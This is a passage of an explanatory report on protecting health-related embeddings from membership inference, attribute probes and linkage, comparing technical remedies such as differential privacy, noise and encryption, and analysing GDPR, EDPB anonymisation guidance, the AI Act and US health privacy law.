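Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a recipient sees. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Ignoring the small allowance δ, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 2.7 when ε is 1, but by nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a standard way to meet the definition, which is to add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of at least

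σ = (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where Δ is the furthest that changing one record can move the output.

Suppose a hospital scales its 768-number embeddings to length 1 and chooses ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, so that σ is about 4.8Δ. If it publishes the average embedding of 10,000 patients, replacing one patient moves the average by at most 2/10,000, and noise of about 0.001 per number is enough. If it publishes each patient's embedding, replacing the patient can move the output by up to 2, and the noise has to be about 9.7 per number, roughly 270 times the size of a typical number in the embedding (about 0.036).

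This is why developers more often apply differential privacy to training, limiting each record's effect on the encoder's parameters and adding noise to the updates. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to models that users query for embeddings. It gives more protection to the layers most vulnerable to membership inference, which lowered the highest risk at the same ε while preserving the model's usefulness.

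Such a guarantee protects the people in the training data, but not someone whose scan the finished encoder processes later. For example, a guarantee for the general images used to train DINOv2 would not protect the CheXpert patients whose sex a probe can predict from the model's embeddings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to combine differential privacy with cryptography, explains that differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns in the population. Attackers rely on these patterns to infer attributes. *Robust Privacy* (2026) likewise argues that a defence limited to training cannot stop a model's outputs from revealing facts about its inputs.

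Even adding noise to released features may protect only the training data. In *CANAL*, Butt, Feng and Tian (2026) consider several hospitals that each use their own private scans to train a model to outline lesions. The models all process a shared set of non-private images. A trusted party then averages their internal features, adds noise and releases the result to train another model. The privacy guarantee covers the patients whose scans trained the hospitals' models, not the people in the shared images.

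The noise worked well for that purpose. On skin images, it lowered the AUROC of a membership attack from 1.00 to about 0.50, and attempts to reconstruct images failed. Strengthening the privacy guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered the overlap between predicted and true outlines by 1.4 points on skin images, 4.2 on colonoscopy images and 5.6 on breast ultrasound. The full reduction in overlap from adding noise could be larger, because Butt and colleagues compare noisy releases only with each other.

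### Adding noise to one person's embedding

Protecting the person whose embedding is released requires local differential privacy, under which any two people's inputs must produce similar outputs. This limits attribute inference. If an attacker starts with even odds on someone's sex, a local guarantee with ε = 1 and no δ limits their confidence to 73%. With ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee offers effectively no protection, although real attacks may fall well short of that limit. *BVFLMSP* (2026), which predicts patients' survival from data held by several parties, adds noise to embeddings before they leave each party. It performed best at ε = 10, the lowest level of noise tested.

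Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, used a weaker privacy guarantee that multiplies ε by the distance between two inputs, so very different texts can produce clearly different outputs. Their method learns which numbers in a text embedding change when sensitive words are deleted, and adds more noise to those numbers. They tested it by trying to recover words from the embeddings of clinical notes, with ε set to 10.

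| Information recovered | No noise | Equal noise on all numbers | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Symptoms | 83% | 38% | 29% |

On a general test of sentence similarity, targeted noise at this level lowered the embeddings' score from 74 to 65, and equal noise lowered it to 61. With ε = 5, the score was 34 with targeted noise and 29 with equal noise. With ε = 40, targeted noise barely lowered the score, but the attack still recovered 48% of sensitive words, compared with 60% without noise.

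Sex could still be poorly hidden despite the 28% figure, because the attack has to recover the right word, whereas simply guessing the patient's sex would be right half the time. A probe trained on noisy embeddings would be a better test. Simpler attacks also withstood the noise better. On the sentence-similarity data at ε = 5, the main attack, which rebuilds whole sentences, recovered 4% of sensitive words, while a small network that only predicts which words are present recovered 18%. Targeting may also help less with scans, where information about sex is spread over many numbers.

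Noise can fail against membership inference too. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) reports that noise calibrated to ε = 1 lowered an attack's accuracy by only about 6% to 12%. The defence drew new noise for every query, so an attacker able to repeat a query could reduce the noise tenfold by averaging 100 answers. Butt and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to each image's features once and storing the result.

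ε alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) found that some ways of rewriting text protected private attributes less well than others despite having a smaller ε. A privacy guarantee can also be defined for a particular attribute. *VoxGuard* (2025) defines attribute privacy for speech by how much the output changes when, for example, the speaker's gender changes and everything else stays the same. Changing one attribute of a voice on its own is often impossible, so the paper also offers a looser definition.

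### Limiting who receives the embedding

A watch could compute embeddings and run a disease detector on the device, so that no embedding reaches the company's servers. This keeps embeddings from attackers who break into the servers or intercept data sent to them. But the company controls the software, so it could still run a probe for antidepressant use on the watch and collect only the result. Keeping embeddings on the device also prevents hospitals or researchers from pooling them.

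Releasing only the task score gives the recipient one number instead of hundreds. The score cannot reveal more about the patient than the embedding it came from, but it can still reveal attributes associated with the task. For example, a high score for pneumothorax suggests a chest tube. The score can also expose people in the head's training data to membership inference, though a smaller head or shorter training reduces that risk. Releasing more scores weakens the protection. If a hospital published exact scores from 768 sufficiently different linear heads with known weights, an attacker could recover an entire 768-dimensional embedding.

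With encrypted computation, a hospital encrypts the embedding, a server runs the head on it without decrypting it, and only the hospital can read the result. *SoK* points out that this prevents the server from inferring attributes from the embedding. It does not limit what the holder of the key can infer, or what the result reveals to anyone who receives it. Encryption can also make the data much larger. Samuelson gives the example of CryptoNets, in which a 784-byte image takes up 367.5 megabytes once encrypted. Packing 4,096 images together reduces this to about 92 kilobytes per image, still some 120 times the original size.

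A hospital can also restrict embeddings to approved researchers who agree not to infer attributes or identify patients. This keeps out strangers and gives the hospital grounds to act against anyone it catches breaking the agreement. The embeddings are unchanged, so a thief or a dishonest recipient, such as a participating hospital, can still attack them. Keeping the encoder private would help against outsiders, because the attacks in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* require running it on other scans. But recipients need the encoder to use their models on new patients, and many encoders are already public.

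### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Attacker it hinders | Labels needed | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE or task-conditional erasure | One who uses linear classifiers to infer the attribute | The attribute, and for the task-conditional version the diagnosis | Lower diagnostic accuracy, mainly when attribute and diagnosis are strongly associated | He and colleagues, chest X-rays and faces |
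| Adversarial training | One who infers the attribute, but only in part | The attribute | Retraining, and lower task accuracy | Elazar and Goldberg, tweets; Olijslager and colleagues, speech |
| Causal bottleneck | Unclear | Every attribute to hide | Speaker verification close to chance | Olijslager and colleagues, speech |
| Replacing records | One who infers the attribute, even with a fresh classifier | The attribute, and every fact to preserve | Loss of information nobody listed | Chen and colleagues, motion, voice and faces |
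| Differentially private training | One who asks whose data trained the encoder | None | Often lower accuracy | Meng and colleagues, models queried for embeddings |
| Noise on each embedding | One who reconstructs the input or infers attributes, if the noise is strong | None, or a list of sensitive words | Similarity score down from 74 to 65 at ε = 10 | Tsai and colleagues, text |
| Smaller head or shorter training | One who asks whose data trained the head | None | Sometimes none | Askari and Golnari, chest X-rays |
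| Processing on the device | One who attacks the company's servers | None | No pooling of embeddings | Reasoning only |
| Releasing only the task score | One who needs the whole embedding | Task labels only | No reuse for other tasks | Reasoning only |
| Encrypted computation | The server that runs the head | None | Much more data and computation | *SoK*, a survey |
| Restricted access and use agreements | Strangers, and recipients who keep their word | None | Slower and narrower sharing | Reasoning only |

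## Data sharing in practice and the law on inferred attributes

Hospitals and companies share embeddings in several ways, and each lets a different party run a probe. Under European data protection law, what that party may do depends on whether the embeddings still relate to identifiable people and whether they reveal anything about health. Two parties holding the same file can have different permissions.

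### Where embeddings are held

Research releases, such as the Boston chest X-ray embeddings that Sellergren and colleagues produced, are the most open form of data sharing. If X-rays are already public, like those in CheXpert, anyone can compute their embeddings with a public encoder, so withholding the embeddings would not protect anyone.

With a hosted service, a hospital or company sends its scans or text to a provider, which runs the encoder and returns the embeddings. The customer may never receive the encoder, as when Google supplied only embeddings to Glocker and colleagues. The provider also handles the original input, so it doesn't need a probe to learn what a clinical note states.

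Organisations that want to search by meaning often keep embeddings in a vector database, which finds the stored entries closest to a new one. A hospital could embed every discharge note, then embed a doctor's query to find similar cases. A linkage attack also works by finding the closest match, so an intruder could use the database's own search tool to carry it out. But these databases often store the original text beside each embedding, and an intruder who gets both will learn more from the text. The embeddings add a separate risk mainly when an organisation assumes they are harmless and protects them less carefully than the text.

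In research across several hospitals, each hospital already has the labelled records that an attacker needs. A company that sells watches or smart beds already has the recordings, the encoder and its customers' names, so it doesn't need anyone to share data with it.

### Reported harm and why it is hard to detect

The attacks described in earlier sections were demonstrations by researchers. None of those studies documents an insurer, employer or thief who inferred someone's illness from an embedding and used it against them.

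Regulators have fined companies for related conduct with other kinds of data. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over data that was supposed to be anonymised but was not. Norway's regulator fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million for processing data about users of the dating app Grindr, according to a notice that Europrivacy republished. The regulator treated this as data about sexual orientation. Both fines show that regulators will act on data that identifies people or indirectly reveals sensitive information about them, but neither is evidence that anyone has exploited embeddings.

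Harm from embeddings would be hard to notice. A probe can run in seconds and leaves the file unchanged. The person affected would see only the outcome, such as a higher premium, which the company could also have based on age or address. Most people flagged by a weak probe for an uncommon illness don't have it, so they would have little reason to suspect a guess about their health. Europeans can ask a company what data it holds about them, but they would have to know which company to ask, and it may have kept only the final decision. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody is running such probes. A regulator would learn more by inspecting which models a company runs on its embeddings.

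### Article 9 and facts revealed indirectly

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent. Barczentewicz quotes the full list in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*. The list includes health, racial or ethnic origin, genetic data and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. It also includes biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, so a bank that verifies customers by their voice embeddings needs an exemption even if it never uses the embeddings to predict illness.

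A company that predicts only sex or age from personal data still needs an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, explains this option in detail in *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026). To rely on it, the company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, have no less intrusive way to achieve it just as well, and show that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

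Under EU law, health data can include inferred facts as well as recorded ones. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a Lithuanian law that required the online publication of officials' declarations of interests, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it can sometimes reveal a person's sexual orientation. The court ruled in 2022 that publishing such data counts as processing a special category of personal data, and it rejected a narrower reading for health data.

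The CJEU went further in 2023, in case C-252/21. Meta was linking people's visits to other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts, and some of those visits could reveal sensitive information. The court held that Article 9 applies if the processing allows such information to be revealed, whether or not it is correct and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

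A third case concerned customers who ordered medicines online from a German pharmacy. The CJEU held that their orders were health data, even without a prescription and even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024).

None of these cases involved embeddings, but the reasoning fits them quite well. A probe infers an illness with some probability, and its wrong predictions are also about someone's health. An embedding is hard to divide into sensitive and harmless parts, as the attempts to delete features showed. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis drew a similar conclusion from the Lithuanian case in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, warning that sensitive inferences may be especially hard to eliminate when machine learning is used, and that removing sensitive fields from a database may not be enough.

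The difficulty with this reading is its breadth. StepFM can predict heart failure from step counts, so every step counter might be collecting health data. Also, an ordinary reader can make deductions from a name or a medicine order, but an embedding reveals nothing until someone trains a probe. None of the three rulings sets a minimum probability, so it is unclear how accurate a probe must be before Article 9 applies. This question matters most for watches, phones and voice recordings, because embeddings of hospital scans come from medical care and, if they are personal data, are very likely health data anyway.

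### The draft test for anonymity

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a hospital that could show its embeddings were anonymous could release them without meeting these conditions. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out how to decide whether data are anonymous. The Board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, but had not published a final version by early December. That may take a while, since the Board took 25 months to finalise its draft guidelines on legitimate interests. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a law firm's summary, notes that most of a draft usually survives consultation.

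Data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

Whether data is personal depends on who holds it. If a hospital sends patient records without names to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them, the Board would judge the records from the institute's position. They could therefore be anonymous at the institute while remaining personal data at the hospital. If a hosted embedding service only follows the hospital's instructions, the Board would judge its data from the hospital's position, so the service could not avoid the GDPR by pointing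 out that it has no names.

The draft then sets three criteria and treats data that meets all of them as anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but its holder has to investigate further.

**No record isolation** means that the data contains no combination of values unique to one person. A record is all the data in the dataset known to relate to the same person, so four X-ray embeddings released under one patient code form a single record. A list of 768 high-precision numbers will almost always be unique, so a release with one embedding per patient fails. An average over 10,000 patients has a much better chance of passing.

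**No linkage** means, in Sidley's summary, that nobody can identify a person by joining the records to other information. Probable matches count as well as certain ones. The Board thinks data is likely to meet this test if the information is not recorded elsewhere and is unrelated to similar information about the same person. Its example is a physiological state that varies over time and that many patients share. A momentary heart rate might qualify, but brain anatomy would not, given how well some encoders matched scans taken a year apart. The Board also warns that it is hard to know whether noise is strong enough to prevent linkage.

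**No inference** means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests, if it relies on the data being tested, and if it could not have come from general knowledge or from data about the wider population.

The last two conditions prevent ordinary statistics from becoming personal data. In one of the Board's examples, a bank finds in anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, then applies this pattern to a new applicant. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the loan records are not, because the applicant was never in them.

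The Board proposes checking whether an inference about a person relies on their data by comparing two releases, A(D) and A(D′), where D is the original records, D′ is the same records without that person, and A is the process that turns records into a release. The inference relies on the person's record if it works only from A(D), and comes from knowledge about people in general if it works equally well from both.

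### Applying the test to a probe for heart failure

Suppose a hospital releases chest X-ray embeddings without names or diagnoses. A recipient trains a probe for heart failure on other people's embeddings, then applies it to one patient's embedding in the release.

The Board's comparison gives different results for training and prediction. The probe's weights describe a pattern across thousands of people, like the pattern in the bank's loan records, and leaving out the patient would not change them. But the prediction depends on the released data, because without the patient's embedding the recipient would have nothing to put into the probe.

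The prediction must also add to what could be inferred from population data. In a technical footnote, the Board says that the data should lead to a significantly different belief that someone could act on. Suppose 5% of the patients have heart failure and the probe is as accurate as the one Kim and colleagues trained. If it detects 70% of the patients with heart failure, a flag raises the probability that a patient has the condition from 5% to 11%. With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of healthy patients, it detects about 10% of those with heart failure, and a flag raises the probability to about 35%.

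Whether this is accurate enough is debatable. The Board requires only enough confidence "in the circumstances at hand" to treat people differently, and it considers a technique successful even if it works on just one person. An insurer could charge someone more because of a 35% risk. In another of its examples, however, the Board finds no violation when someone infers salaries from a company's data but is right about only one employee and cannot tell which. A hospital could argue that the same reasoning covers a probe that is wrong about most of the people it flags. The insurer's example seems closer to the Board's definition, because an insurer can act on a risk score without knowing which customers are ill.

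What the recipient already knows also matters. Apple's pulse embeddings improved on predictions from basic facts for antidepressant use but not for cancer, so a prediction about antidepressant use is much more likely to be meaningful than one about cancer. The legal test resembles researchers' comparison with imputation, although the Board sets no numerical threshold.

The prediction is specific only if the recipient can connect it to an identifiable person. Holders of the same file differ most in whether they can do this.

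| Holder | What it can connect to the embedding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital that made the release and kept its files | Names and full records | Personal data |
| A hosted service acting for that hospital | Judged from the hospital's position | Personal data |
| Another hospital with earlier X-rays of some of the same patients | Names, if linkage works | Personal data if a match is reasonably likely |
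| A university with no other patient records and strict security | Perhaps nothing | Possibly anonymous |
| Anyone, if the file is public | Whatever any reader has | Hard to defend as anonymous |

How the law treats a file without names therefore depends largely on whether its records can be linked to people. Concept erasure does little to prevent such linking. LEACE changes embeddings so little that each one remains unique and probably almost as easy to match. Erasure might make a prediction of heart failure less meaningful, but it would not make the released file anonymous.

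The university in the table would still have to consider who else might obtain the file. The Board lists rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals among the possible attackers, and advises against assuming that someone lacks a motive. It generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A contract that forbids identification counts for less than a legal ban and should only supplement technical measures. A recipient without the skills for an attack may be able to hire someone who has them. The Board expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of such attacks, so it recommends reassessing the risk periodically.

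The Board would treat a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, including the few highly exposed patients whom Knolle and colleagues found, so a low average risk is not enough. The Board counts membership inference as a possible violation and applies the same approach to AI models, so a hospital that publishes a diagnostic head may have to test the model as well as the embeddings.

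The GDPR's definition of personal data could still change. In *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, Rijo (2026) describes a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states agreed their position on data protection in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

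### The AI Act and labels for bias testing

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data to infer and sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sex, age or health. Using voice embeddings to sort callers by race could therefore break the ban, but sorting them by sex would not. Sorting people by sex or age could still count as a high-risk use, which brings extra obligations. The ban also excludes the labelling of lawfully obtained biometric datasets, so it should not stop researchers from adding race labels to recordings to test whether a model works equally well for everyone.

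Auditing a model for bias or erasing an attribute from its embeddings requires labels for that attribute, and the GDPR makes some labels harder to use than others. A hospital can compare error rates between men and women, or between age groups, with an ordinary legal basis. Using race or health labels also requires an exemption from Article 9.

Article 10 of the AI Act, in its 2024 version, lets providers of high-risk systems use special category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended. The ban on passing data on would make it difficult for hospitals to pool race labels under this provision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed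 extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. The amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, so a hospital should check their final wording before relying on the 2024 conditions.

An eraser that narrows a gap in missed diagnoses could plausibly count as correcting bias. An eraser that only hides an illness from recipients protects privacy, so the hospital would probably need another exemption to use the health labels. The Board's draft confirms that anonymisation is itself processing, which requires a legal basis and, for special categories of data, an exemption. A watch company that wants to remove information about antidepressant use from customers' embeddings might therefore have to ask some of those customers for explicit consent to use their medication records.

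### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a watch company that sells directly to consumers.

HIPAA does not restrict data that an organisation has properly de-identified. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. A hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. It can also remove 18 types of identifier, provided that it doesn't know of a way to identify people from what remains. An embedding contains no name or address, but the 18 types include voice prints and any other unique identifying characteristic, so a distinctive embedding might not qualify. Both methods concern identity, so if nobody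 can identify the patient, a probe that detects heart failure does not by itself make the data subject to HIPAA again.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closer to the European rulings. It covers many businesses outside HIPAA, and its definition of health data includes information inferred from non-health data by machine learning. A watch company would need customers' consent to predict their antidepressant use from their pulse, unless the prediction was necessary for a service they had requested. It would need a separate signed authorisation to sell those predictions, and customers could sue over violations.

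The Washington definition covers inferred information that a company uses to associate a consumer with a health condition. A company that stored pulse embeddings for another purpose and never ran a probe might therefore fall outside this part of the definition. Under the reasoning in the Meta case, European law could treat the same embeddings as health data because someone could use them to reveal health information, whatever the company intended.
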